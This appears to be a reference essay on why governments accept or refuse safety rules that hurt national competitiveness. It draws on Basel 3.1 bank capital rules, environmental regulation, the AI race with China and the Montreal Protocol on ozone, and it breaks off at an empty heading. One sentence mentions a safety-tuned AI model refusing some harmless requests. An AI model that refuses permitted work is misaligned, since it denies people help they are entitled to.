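# When governments accept safety costs that reduce national competitiveness

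## The choice between a safer technology and a competitive one

A safety rule can put a country at a disadvantage against rivals that do without it. The country's firms may lose customers, its engineers may fall behind, or its armed forces may give up a weapon that others keep. Governments sometimes accept this disadvantage, but often they refuse it or delay the decision. In January 2025, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority, postponed a set of international bank safety standards known as Basel 3.1 by a year, to 1 January 2027. It cited uncertainty about when the United States would apply them, along with "competitiveness and growth considerations". Zawya reported at the time that American banks were fighting the standards fiercely at home.

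The regulator still supported the standards, which date from the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis. A year later, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026), the policy statement containing the final rules, maintained that they would correct weaknesses the crisis had exposed. So a government can believe in a danger, have a rule ready, and hold back because of what another country is doing. Whether it holds back depends on several conditions, which are easier to distinguish with a few defined terms and some arithmetic.

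### Terms

The *safety cost* is what a country gives up in money, speed or performance by requiring a safer technology or practice. In banking, the safer practice is to fund a larger share of lending with capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses when loans go bad, and the cost is mostly more expensive credit. *Competitiveness* is a country's ability to hold market share, technological lead or military strength against rivals. A safety cost does not always reduce competitiveness. If every country raised its capital requirements at the same time, borrowers everywhere would pay a little more, but no country's banks would lose much ground to another's.

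A *remedy* is a rule or technical measure meant to reduce a danger. A *substitute* is a safer technology that does enough of the same job to replace the dangerous one, as a harmless coolant might replace a toxic one. A country can have a remedy without a substitute. If it bans the toxic coolant before anyone has invented another, it loses refrigeration.

A *unilateral measure* is a safety rule that a country adopts whether or not its rivals do the same. A *conditional measure* takes effect, or stays in effect, only if rivals adopt something similar. Many real rules fall between the two. The British regulator set its own dates for Basel 3.1 and had the power to keep them, but it postponed them when the American timetable became doubtful. It postponed the rules on banks' internal models of trading risk further, to 1 January 2028. In *Basel 3.1*, David Bailey, the regulator's head of prudential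 policy, explained that trading is an especially international business and that the extra time would let officials consider developments elsewhere.

### Leaders, legislature and regulator

"The government" can mean elected leaders, the legislature or a regulator, which have different powers and concerns. Elected leaders (a president, or a prime minister and cabinet) answer for growth, jobs and defence. The legislature sets the regulator's goals by statute and can change them. The regulator, which has a narrower duty than the other two, usually drafts the technical rule and decides when it takes effect.

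Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed the Basel 3.1 bank rules after consulting Treasury ministers. A 2023 law had given the regulator a secondary objective of supporting Britain's international competitiveness and growth, below its primary objective of keeping banks safe and sound. The regulator says this new objective did not apply to the Basel 3.1 rules. For these it had only a weaker duty to "have regard" to competitiveness, although it adds that it considered the matter strongly.

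In the United States, by contrast, the statute Congress uses to govern agency rule-making does not explicitly require agencies to weigh costs against benefits, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking*. The main general requirement comes from a presidential order, which a later president can amend or revoke. The United States had not adopted the bank rules, but three agencies, including the Federal Reserve, had proposed a version in 2023. They met what the law firm Debevoise (2026) calls significant backlash and did not issue a new proposal until 2026.

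### A simple accounting rule

The following rule is this reference's own simplification. It serves to separate the conditions from one another, and it makes no claim that governments actually decide this way. A country accepts the safety cost if

p × L × e > C

Here p is the decision-maker's estimate of the chance of harm, L is the country's loss if the harm occurs, e is the share of the expected harm that the remedy removes, and C is the cost, including compliance and whatever the country loses to its rivals. All the terms have to cover the same period, so a yearly chance of harm goes with a yearly cost.

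In a hypothetical example, leaders believe that a technology has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and that the disaster would cost the country $1,000 billion. The expected loss is $20 billion a year. A rule that removes half of that loss (e = 0.5) would save an expected $10 billion a year, which justifies a cost of $6 billion.

Now suppose a rival keeps the dangerous technology and a disaster there would also do its damage here. The domestic rule is as strict and costs as much as before, but it removes only a tenth of the danger. Its expected gain drops to $2 billion, which no longer covers its cost. Leaders could justify the rule only if they put the yearly chance of disaster above 6%, three times their original estimate.

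The table shows variations on the same example. All its figures are invented. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year, except L, which is the loss from one disaster.

| Situation | p | L | e | Expected gain | C | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 1,000 | 0.5 | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| Leaders think the disaster half as likely | 1% | 1,000 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | No |
| A rival keeps the technology and its disasters spread | 2% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 2 | 6 | No |
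| The same, but a cheap substitute appears | 2% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| The rival adopts the same rule | 2% | 1,000 | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | Yes |

A government weighs the harm it expects a safety rule to prevent against the competitiveness the country would lose. It counts only harm to its own country, and its estimate depends on how likely and how severe it believes that harm to be, and on how much of the danger it thinks the rule would remove. A substitute for the dangerous technology reduces the competitive loss. If it reduces the loss enough, a country can act alone even when its own rule removes little of the danger. The loss can also include military disadvantage, which nobody can estimate with much confidence.

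Rivals can affect both sides of the inequality. If they refuse the rule, e may fall because the danger persists abroad, and C may rise because customers or talent move there. When a danger is purely local, as with a factory that poisons only its own river, foreign factories do not affect e, and competition matters only through C. The inequality treats the rival's conduct as fixed, whereas in formal models of races the rival makes its own calculation in response.

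### Published versions of the sum

The left-hand side of the rule has long been used in policy analysis. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, use nearly the same expression. They multiply the probability of a successful attack by the losses and the reduction in risk, then subtract the cost of the security measure. Since nobody knows the probability of another attack like that of 11 September 2001, they calculate how likely an attack must be for a measure to pay for itself. A second barrier in front of the cockpit door, at $13.5 million a year for the whole US fleet, would pay for itself if there were one otherwise successful attack every 200 years. Air marshals, at $1.2 billion a year, would require more than two every year. People who disagree about the threat can still use these results by comparing them with the rate of attacks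 they expect.

Bank regulators have estimated both sides of this trade-off. The Basel Committee, the international body that wrote the bank standards, published *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* in 2010. It starts from the historical finding that a country has a banking crisis about once in 20 to 25 years, a yearly chance of 4 to 5%. The median study put the total loss from a crisis at around 60% of a year's output, so cutting the yearly chance by one percentage point is worth 0.6% of output a year. Each extra percentage point of capital, measured against a bank's risk-weighted assets, lowered output by a median of 0.09%. The extra point is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance of a crisis by more than 0.15 percentage points. If the damage from crises is only temporary, with a loss of around 20%, the threshold rises to 0.45 percentage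 points.

The Committee conceded that the hard part was estimating how much capital reduces the chance of a crisis, but its models consistently showed that the effect shrinks as capital rises. Going from 7% capital to 8% reduced the likelihood three times as much as going from 10% to 11%. A rule can therefore pass the test at one level of strictness and fail it at a higher one, so people arguing over whether to regulate are often disagreeing about how strict the rule should be.

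The value of one safety measure also depends on which others are in place. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for capital across the banking system from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%. It had set the earlier figure in 2015, about 5 percentage points lower than it otherwise would have, because it judged that credible arrangements for winding up failed banks would make crises rarer and less costly. Bank staff still put the benefit of the remaining capital, compared with levels before the 2008 crisis, at around £15 billion of output a year.

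These calculations largely leave out what a country loses to rivals. Stewart and Mueller count the cost of providing the security measure, and the Basel Committee counts mainly the higher cost of credit. Neither had much reason to include losses to rivals, since air marshals do not compete internationally and the Basel standards were meant for every member country. For a country that may have to act alone, these losses can be the largest part of C.

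In artificial intelligence, people dispute every part of this trade-off. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench a measure that does not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave the country exposed to serious harm.

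Jones (2025) estimates the justified spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* At the value he puts on a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year if the spending eliminated the risk, or about 1% if it removed only a fifth of it. In his fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even with no weight on future generations. These figures cover only spending to reduce risk, so a country that slowed its own AI firms would also have to count any lead it lost.

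AI firms say this loss would be large. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises the case for giving up regulation to gain speed, quotes OpenAI's warning that even modest compliance requirements could "undermine our national security" by slowing progress, and Google's complaint that policymakers have often ignored the harm misguided rules do to national competitiveness. Both claims are about C, and both companies would bear part of it. They may be right, but a government would want an independent estimate.

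### What the rule leaves out

A single figure for the cost of a safety rule doesn't show who pays it. The Basel Committee assumed that banks would pass the whole cost of extra capital on to borrowers, but noted that they had other choices. On average, banks could absorb the cost of one more percentage point of capital by cutting operating expenses by 4% or by accepting a fall of two percentage points in shareholders' return on equity. Borrowers, bank staff and shareholders would be unlikely to lobby in the same way over those outcomes. A total can also hide effects on particular lines of business. Bailey wrote that the British rules would not raise requirements for the banking sector overall, yet the regulator still held back the part on trading models, where the banks compete across borders.

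The rule also doesn't specify whose p, L and C to use. If a banking crisis occurs every 20 to 25 years, a minister who serves for five years has roughly a one-in-five chance of being in office for the next one, but hears complaints about expensive credit or departing businesses every year. A regulator whose job is to prevent crises may weigh the same figures quite differently, so the two can disagree even when both understand the facts.

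The inequality compares one period's gain with one period's cost, so it leaves out how long a decision lasts. A lost industry may not come back when a rule is repealed, and a postponed rule may or may not return. The British delay had an end date, and the Prudential Regulation Authority shortened the transition so that the standards would still apply in full from 1 January 2030. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reported in May 2026 that the American proposal of that year had no implementation date.

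The Congressional Research Service, in *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements*, found that recent American proposals and final rules would together cut banks' required core capital by 5.6% to 7.9% from its November 2025 level. A country that waits for its rival to act may find that the rival has adopted a weaker rule than the one they agreed on.

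## How much competitiveness a safety rule costs

When a country adopts a safety rule and its rivals don't, the most visible part of its competitive loss is the cost of compliance. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), Dechezleprêtre and Sato report that American manufacturers spent an average of 0.4% of turnover on complying with environmental regulations in 2005, while paper mills, steelworks and oil refineries spent about 1%. A firm can absorb this cost and earn less, or raise its prices and lose customers to foreign producers that don't have to pay it.

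A rule can also delay a product. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Chinese regulators held back the search company Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, for roughly six months while they completed a security assessment. The safer product may also perform worse. A farmer who gives up a potent fumigant may lose more of the crop to pests, and an AI model that refuses dangerous requests may refuse some harmless ones. Some firms leave. They may close a plant, or they may build the next one in a country with laxer rules, in which case the loss takes years to show up.

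### The record in environmental regulation

Environmental rules offer the longest record of such losses, because they have differed between countries, and even between neighbouring counties, since the 1970s. Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed studies that measured what happened after the rules took effect. They concluded that a country that adopts such rules first can expect small short-run losses in trade, jobs, investment and productivity, mostly in a few energy-intensive industries that can't easily pass the cost on. Transport costs, the quality of local workers and closeness to customers affect where firms produce far more than environmental rules do.

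One study of trade covered 42 countries between 1996 and 2011. When the gap in energy prices between two trading partners widened by 10%, imports rose by 0.2%. Energy prices explained only 0.01% of the variation in trade.

The evidence on jobs comes mainly from the US Clean Air Act, which imposes stricter rules on counties whose air fails federal standards, so researchers can compare plants there with plants elsewhere. One study estimated that the strictly regulated counties lost around 590,000 jobs between 1972 and 1987, or 3.4% of American manufacturing employment. Some of those jobs probably moved to other counties, which would make the national loss smaller. Even so, another study estimated that affected workers lost the equivalent of 20% of their previous earnings, mostly because of unemployment.

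Studies of plant location give less consistent results. In New York State, strictly regulated counties attracted nearly 63% fewer relocating plants than other counties, but comparisons between whole states found little or no effect. Moving a factory across a county line is easier than moving it abroad, so a national rule would probably have a smaller effect than the one found in New York.

Newer research has focused on carbon prices and "leakage", the rise in emissions abroad that follows a cut at home. Leakage is an imperfect measure of competitiveness, but much of it occurs because production moves to foreign firms. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, an OECD working paper on manufacturing in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020, puts the median rate at about 3% and the average at 14%. The average is higher because rates are high in some industries, such as basic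 metals, and in some small open economies. For cement and steel, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, another OECD paper, estimates that trade offset around 13% of the domestic cuts. When the pollutant is global, a leakage rate of 14% also reduces e, the share of the harm that the rule removes, by about a seventh.

Investment may respond more than trade does. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) pooled studies of schemes that cap emissions and let firms trade permits. Three studies of international trade showed no significant effect overall, but four studies of investment showed a significant shift away from the regulated areas. This happened even in China's pilot schemes, where the carbon price averaged about $5 a tonne. Computer models had forecast a leakage rate of 27% on average, with estimates from below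 zero to 90%. Many of these models assume that capital can't move, so they leave out shifts in investment, for which the observed evidence is clearest.

Governments also tend to protect the industries that would suffer most. In the early phases of the European carbon market, for example, vulnerable industries received generous allocations of free permits. Many of the small effects in this literature therefore come from rules that governments had already softened, so they are weaker evidence of how a strict rule without exemptions would affect competitiveness.

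### Forecast costs and actual costs

Before a rule takes effect, governments have to rely on forecasts of its cost. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared forecasts with actual costs for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules, most of them American. It used only the regulators' forecasts, since companies have a reason to exaggerate, and generally counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost came within 25% of it. The regulators overestimated the total cost of 12 rules and underestimated that of 6.

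Some rules cost less than expected because they removed less pollution than expected, so their lower cost does not show that safety is usually cheaper than forecast. For rules from the two main federal agencies in the sample, forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution were too high about as often as they were too low. Regulators consistently overestimated unit costs when the rule used economic incentives such as tradable permits, which let firms look for the cheapest method. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2017) found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits across 34 further comparisons. If both are too high by a similar proportion, the case for the rule hardly changes.

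Regulators often misjudge how firms will comply. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 studies of 13 rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency. For 10 of the 13, firms chose different methods from those the agency expected. For instance, the agency assumed that railways would rebuild most of their existing long-distance locomotives within ten years to meet an emissions standard, but they rebuilt only 6% of the engines. For six rules, the agency gave too little weight to new technology, some of which was already in development.

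These comparisons cover only the costs that somebody counted. According to Harrington and colleagues, agencies routinely count equipment and running costs but leave out managers' attention, disrupted production, discouraged investment and slower innovation. A few researchers have tried to capture some of these hidden costs by estimating how much a firm's total costs rise for each dollar it reports spending on pollution control. One study of 11 industries found a rise of 80 cents, which implies savings elsewhere in the business. A study of steel found rises of up to $12.

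### The bill for AI safety

The same disagreement about hidden costs has arisen over artificial intelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander argues that safety rules won't make the United States fall behind China, partly because they add at most 1 to 2% to the cost of training a model. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply on the blog Strange Loop Canon, traces the estimate to findings by METR and Apollo, two organisations that test AI models. The reply compares about $25 million for internal testing with $25 billion for training runs. That ratio is only 0.1%, so a range of 1 to 2% leaves ample room for other expenses.

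According to the reply, the cost estimate is broadly right but measures the wrong thing. Evaluators need engineers' time, extra coordination slows each round of experiments, and talented recruits may avoid a company with more compliance work. The author gives the example of Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but in his or her view holds the business back by far more than that. The author doesn't measure this effect and concedes that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to justify it.

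Still, regulators' forecasts do omit costs of this kind, so the objection deserves weight. Nobody has shown that the multipliers from manufacturing apply to AI, but if they did, a 2% compliance cost would raise total costs by 1.6% to 24%. The estimate also covers only the training of large models. It doesn't measure what companies that build products on those models spend to comply with other rules, including a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination and a Utah law that requires chatbots to disclose they are AI.

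By a rough calculation, a long review delays a developer far more than a small rise in costs does. Between 2020 and 2022, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, fell by about 70% a year. At that rate, a developer whose costs rose by 1% could train the same model at the old price after about three days, and one whose costs rose by 2% could do so after about six. A six-month review such as Ernie Bot's lasts at least thirty times as long.

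A rule that delays training or research reduces a company's technological lead more directly than one that delays a model's release. A company waiting for permission to release a model loses customers and revenue, but it may lose little of its lead because it can keep developing the next one.

### The American lead as a budget of time

In December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, are some months behind the strongest American models. Test scores can make the gap look smaller. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the top American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. But two models can score almost equally on a test that has become easy for both, even if one came out months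 earlier or does much better at harder work.

A government can give up some months of its country's lead over rivals in exchange for safety. If the United States were six months ahead, a rule that delayed all American developers once by six weeks would leave them about four and a half months ahead. A rule that permanently slowed their progress by 10% would shrink the lead by 1.2 months a year and eliminate it in five years. A single pause can therefore reduce a lead less than a mild but permanent slowdown.

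This arithmetic assumes that Chinese developers would move at the same speed whatever the Americans do. If they depend on copying American advances, slowing the Americans would slow them too, and the American lead would shrink less. Better security might even lengthen the lead by preventing theft, although *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* expresses doubt that theft explains much of China's current progress. Other policies can matter more than safety rules. The reply summarises Alexander as arguing that the United States has about ten times China's computing power, and that decisions about chip exports could move that advantage to anywhere between 1.7 and 30 times.

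Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), and their median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by two to three days.

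That estimate is of how long the danger is delayed, which differs from the competitive loss. Anthropic may lose up to six weeks or more to its competitors, depending on how much useful work it can do while it waits. Because other American developers can carry on, the United States may lose almost nothing, but the danger is delayed by only a few days. A government that imposed the delay on every American developer would probably postpone the danger for longer, but it would give up part of the national lead.

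### Whether deregulation buys a lasting lead

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, the rules slow development appreciably, and reaching the frontier first makes the country safer despite the new dangers. He rejects all three assumptions. The first two directly concern how much competitiveness a country loses by adopting a safety rule.

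Abiri cites how quickly Chinese developers caught up as evidence against a lasting lead. They closed most of the gap with the United States on Chatbot Arena in thirteen months, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. The United States also attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. Knowledge spreads through openly released models and researchers who change jobs, and Chinese developers with restricted access to chips learned to use them more efficiently.

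This is good evidence that any particular advantage is short-lived, but weaker evidence that the leader will stop leading. Almost two years after the period Abiri's figures cover, the best Chinese open-weight models were still some months behind, so American developers had kept replacing the advantages they lost. A country can stay a few months ahead indefinitely even if its rivals match each advance within a year. The value of that lead depends on what the country can do in those months. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits.

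Short leads also create a difficulty for Abiri's position. A delay of several months would matter little to a country ten years ahead, but it could erase a six-month lead. When AI advances spread faster, a lead is worth less, but a slow rule can also erase it more easily.

Abiri's evidence that well-designed rules slow firms only slightly is mixed. The British financial regulator's "sandbox", in which firms test new products under supervision, cut the average time to authorisation by 40%, and firms that completed their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But better firms may have been more likely to enter and finish the scheme. The comparison is also between two kinds of regulation, so it isn't evidence that regulated firms move faster than unregulated ones. American drug approval is a more useful precedent. The median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9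 after reforms that set deadlines and gave the regulator more resources. The length of a safety review evidently depends a good deal on how the government runs it.

Abiri also relies on the Porter hypothesis, the economist Michael Porter's idea that well-designed environmental rules can prompt innovations that more than cover the cost of compliance. Dechezleprêtre and Sato found strong evidence that environmental rules lead firms to invent cleaner technology, but the benefits had not outweighed the costs for the regulated firms. In the car industry, almost all the work on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles took the place of work on combustion engines. A safety rule for AI might likewise produce better safety techniques without making the developers who pay for them more competitive.

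Abiri's argument about China is stronger. Since 2023 China has required security assessments for generative AI services offered to the public, although American companies often compare themselves with rivals who face no rules. The delay to Ernie Bot was one effect of that requirement. An American rule that caused a similar delay would have put American companies at less of a disadvantage than the delay alone suggests. This offset has probably shrunk since then, because most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork had become standard.

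### What the White House has asked for

The US government has recently favoured safety measures that add expense but take little time. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

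For companies that spend billions of dollars on training, a safety team and an auditor are minor expenses, and neither has to delay a model. The Accord would slow companies down more if the January standards required them to wait for an auditor's approval before training or releasing a model.

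## Belief that the danger is serious and falls at home

Officials can ask for an auditor or a safety team without being very worried. Before they accept a rule that would make their country lose market share or a technological lead, they have to believe that the harm is likely or very large, and that a good part of it would fall on their own citizens.

Governments rarely start out believing that a danger is serious and falls at home. Typically a scientist reports a finding, expert bodies assess it, the public may or may not become alarmed, and eventually someone in government estimates the domestic harm. In the case of ozone depletion, the United States went through all these steps between 1974 and 1987, while most European governments read the same papers and resisted controls on the chemicals responsible.

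### Ozone from 1974 to 1987

Manufacturers first used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators because they were safer than the alternatives, which were flammable or toxic. They later used CFCs in air conditioners and, most of all, as the propellant in spray cans. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper arguing that these gases drift slowly into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine atoms there. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the earth from much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, and the reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, so it can destroy more ozone.

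The independent scientist James Lovelock had already detected CFCs in the atmosphere. But he assumed they were inert and harmless, as the political scientist Peter Haas notes in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), so his measurement alarmed nobody. Molina and Rowland explained how CFCs could destroy ozone. Researchers had connected ozone loss with skin cancer three years earlier, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). One estimate was that losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 extra cases a year.

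Industry attacked the science. A senior executive at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative". Companies also argued that a year's delay would do no harm, so the government could wait for more research. But some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for a century or more, so each year's emissions would go on destroying ozone long after the research was complete.

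American consumers quickly cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. Sunstein says they did so because skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up spray cans takes little sacrifice.

In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the stratosphere and endanger health. The agency needed this low threshold for official belief because, as the sociologist Reiner Grundmann points out in *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012), nobody had yet shown that ozone levels had fallen, that more ultraviolet light was reaching the ground, or that anyone had come to harm. The EPA banned most CFC aerosols in 1978.

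Official belief in the danger then weakened. The Reagan administration took office sceptical of further controls, and in 1982 members of the American delegation to the international talks indicated that they would not have banned aerosols had they known what they knew now. The position changed again in 1983, apparently in part because the EPA had a new head. The United States began asking other countries to copy its aerosol ban, which would benefit Americans at almost no further cost to them.

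In May 1985 three British scientists, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% between 1957 and 1984. By 1987 the "hole" was as large as the United States. In a 1986 assessment, NASA and the World Meteorological Organization concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone. In 1987 the Senate voted 80–2 to ask President Reagan to seek an immediate freeze on CFCs, a prompt cut of at least 50%, and eventually their virtual elimination. That September, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve CFCs by 1998.

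The United States had already committed itself when a panel identified CFCs as the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1988. It acted on a strong theory, an authoritative forecast and an alarming observation that experts had not yet fully explained. A government that waited for the cause to be established would have missed the Montreal negotiations.

### The same science in Europe

European governments had access to the same papers, and British scientists had discovered the ozone hole. Yet Britain, France and Italy urged a policy of "wait and learn", and European leaders accused the Americans of scaremongering. In the 1970s the European Community had settled for voluntary codes on emissions. As American output of CFCs fell, Europe became the dominant source.

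Public opinion explains some of the difference. In most European countries people cared little about ozone, so ministers heard mainly from companies, which warned that regulation would eliminate tens of thousands of jobs. The British government listened closely to the producer Imperial Chemical Industries. The cost was also higher. Britain earned substantial foreign exchange from exporting CFCs, and an aerosol ban would have hurt its economy, whereas it no longer hurt America's.

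Europeans also saw the United States as an interested party. It was asking them to accept a cost it had already paid, and the European Community suspected that American firms had secretly developed substitutes. Suspicion of a rival's commercial motives gives a government some reason to discount the rival's science too.

Under the accounting rule, a higher C was enough for Britain to refuse, even if it judged the danger to be as great as the United States did. But British officials argued in public about the science, so it is unclear whether they doubted the danger or found doubt convenient. Grundmann leans towards the second explanation. He describes Britain as a hardliner that cited scientific uncertainty until other members outmanoeuvred it within Europe, and that accepted the result only after Margaret Thatcher took up environmental causes.

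Britain's Stratospheric Ozone Review Group published reports in 1987 and 1988, and the European Community's twelve members agreed to a ban in March 1989. By then the evidence was stronger, the public was more worried, and producers saw more profit in substitutes. Any of these could have changed British minds, so the timing doesn't show why they changed. It is hard to treat belief in a danger as a condition separate from cost, because a government facing a large bill has a motive to demand better evidence.

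### What the United States expected to gain

The EPA estimated how much the Montreal Protocol's cuts would be worth to Americans, both under the treaty and if the United States made them alone. The amounts below are in billions of 1985 dollars and exclude benefits to people abroad.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Treaty in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the US | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
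| Cost to the US | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Expected ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Expected ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The benefits were mainly to health. The agency projected that, without controls, more than five million Americans would die from skin cancer by 2165 and there would be more than 25 million cases of cataract. Halving CFCs would reduce the deaths to about 200,000 and the cataract cases to about two million.

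Acting alone would break even if the true benefit was $21 billion, about 1.5% of the EPA's estimate of $1,373 billion. With the treaty in force, the break-even point fell to 0.6%.

The last two rows of the table show how much unilateral action could achieve. American cuts alone would have prevented about a third of the expected ozone loss by 2050 but only a fiftieth by 2100, because other countries' emissions would have overwhelmed the cuts. The agency valued the several decades of better protection at well over a third of the treaty's expected benefits, and by its estimates they were worth many times the cost.

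Ordinary scientific error was unlikely to erase such a large margin. Haas notes that projections of harm to health were very sensitive to how fast CFC emissions would grow. Raising the assumed growth rate from 1.2% to 2.5% a year increased the projected effects by 90%, a large change but still less than a factor of two.

The EPA chose a low discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts mark down future benefits. A higher rate could have weakened the case for acting alone much more. That case depended more on how much Americans in 1987 cared about Americans in 2100 than on any detail of atmospheric chemistry. If the rate rises by four percentage points, a death avoided a century from now counts for only about 2% as much, which is close to the break-even point. The total benefits wouldn't have shrunk that far, because some of them would have come much sooner.

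The ratio of benefits to costs is lower for the world as a whole. Building on a Canadian study from 1997, Sunstein puts the global costs up to 2060 at $235 billion and the benefits at about $1,130 billion, or nearly five to one. The treaty would break even if the benefits were only about 21% of that estimate. It still looks worthwhile, but a large enough error in the estimates could change that conclusion.

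The danger at home also varied by country. Skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin, so Sunstein suggests that countries where most people have dark skin may have had relatively little to gain from cuts. Developing countries were unwilling to make cuts for their own expected benefits alone, so wealthier countries had to offer them money and more time.

### Whether the figures decided anything

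Sunstein argues that the United States acted on the costs and benefits it perceived at home. The Montreal Protocol was expected to bring Americans large benefits at very little cost. The United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which appeared to offer Americans small benefits at a high cost.

After the Senate vote, the EPA wanted strict controls on ozone-depleting chemicals and the White House budget office didn't. A study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers then found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far outweighed the cost of controls, using either the industry's cost estimate or the EPA's. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, called the study a major break in the dispute.

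Grundmann rejects this account. He argues that cost-benefit analysis was not decisive and that the treaty came about despite Reagan's long resistance. A coalition of officials and scientists from the EPA, NASA, the State Department and elsewhere pushed for controls until it prevailed. Several chance political circumstances helped. American producers wanted their European competitors to face the same restrictions, and the Greens' entry into the German parliament weakened European opposition.

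Both men rely on Benedick's book, and the order of events reconciles much of what they say. The State Department drew up its principles for a treaty in November 1986, and the next year a Senate resolution urged Reagan to endorse "the United States' original position". The dispute that the economists helped to settle came after that. Their study therefore can't have created the American position, but it may well have protected it from officials who wanted to retreat. Nobody can say whether the position would have survived without the study.

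Sunstein's claim is also looser than Grundmann's rebuttal suggests. He doesn't argue that nations always follow such calculations, and he gives weight to an informal version, in which senators and voters who had never seen the EPA's table sensed that the harm was serious and the cost small. This version is much harder to refute, but also harder to test, since almost any popular and affordable measure would fit it.

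Daniel Magraw, a former US official, gives another reason for doubt in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008). He recalls that no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis had a strong role in American climate policy between 1992 and 2001, when he served in government. Agencies bargained with one another, each with its own mandate, values and legal limits. His account is evidence of how Washington works in general, but it concerns climate policy and is not direct evidence about Montreal.

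Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan, in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008), accept that perceived domestic costs and benefits matter a great deal, but they object to how analysts estimate the benefits when a danger includes a small chance of catastrophe. The climate estimates Sunstein used had in effect converted very large, uncertain losses into much smaller, certain ones. When most of a danger lies in its worst cases, an official who reads only the average forecast could easily conclude that there is little to worry about. Orszag and Dinan suggest that governments think of the cost of controls as an insurance premium. The case for ozone controls didn't depend on this reasoning, because the cancers the EPA projected were enough to justify them.

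Haas argues that the belief reached governments through what he calls an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in several countries who shared an understanding of the problem and wanted controls. Its members gathered the evidence, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and in some cases took over decision-making channels. By persuading the United States and DuPont, they changed the circumstances in which every other government and company had to decide.

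Haas based this on more than 35 interviews between 1988 and 1990, and on files from the State Department and the United Nations. Interviewees who had just won a famous victory may have overstated their part in it. But the network does explain how American policy kept moving while the White House was reluctant, which the cost figures don't. The scientists had allies inside the agencies that drafted the policy.

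### What Americans believe about AI

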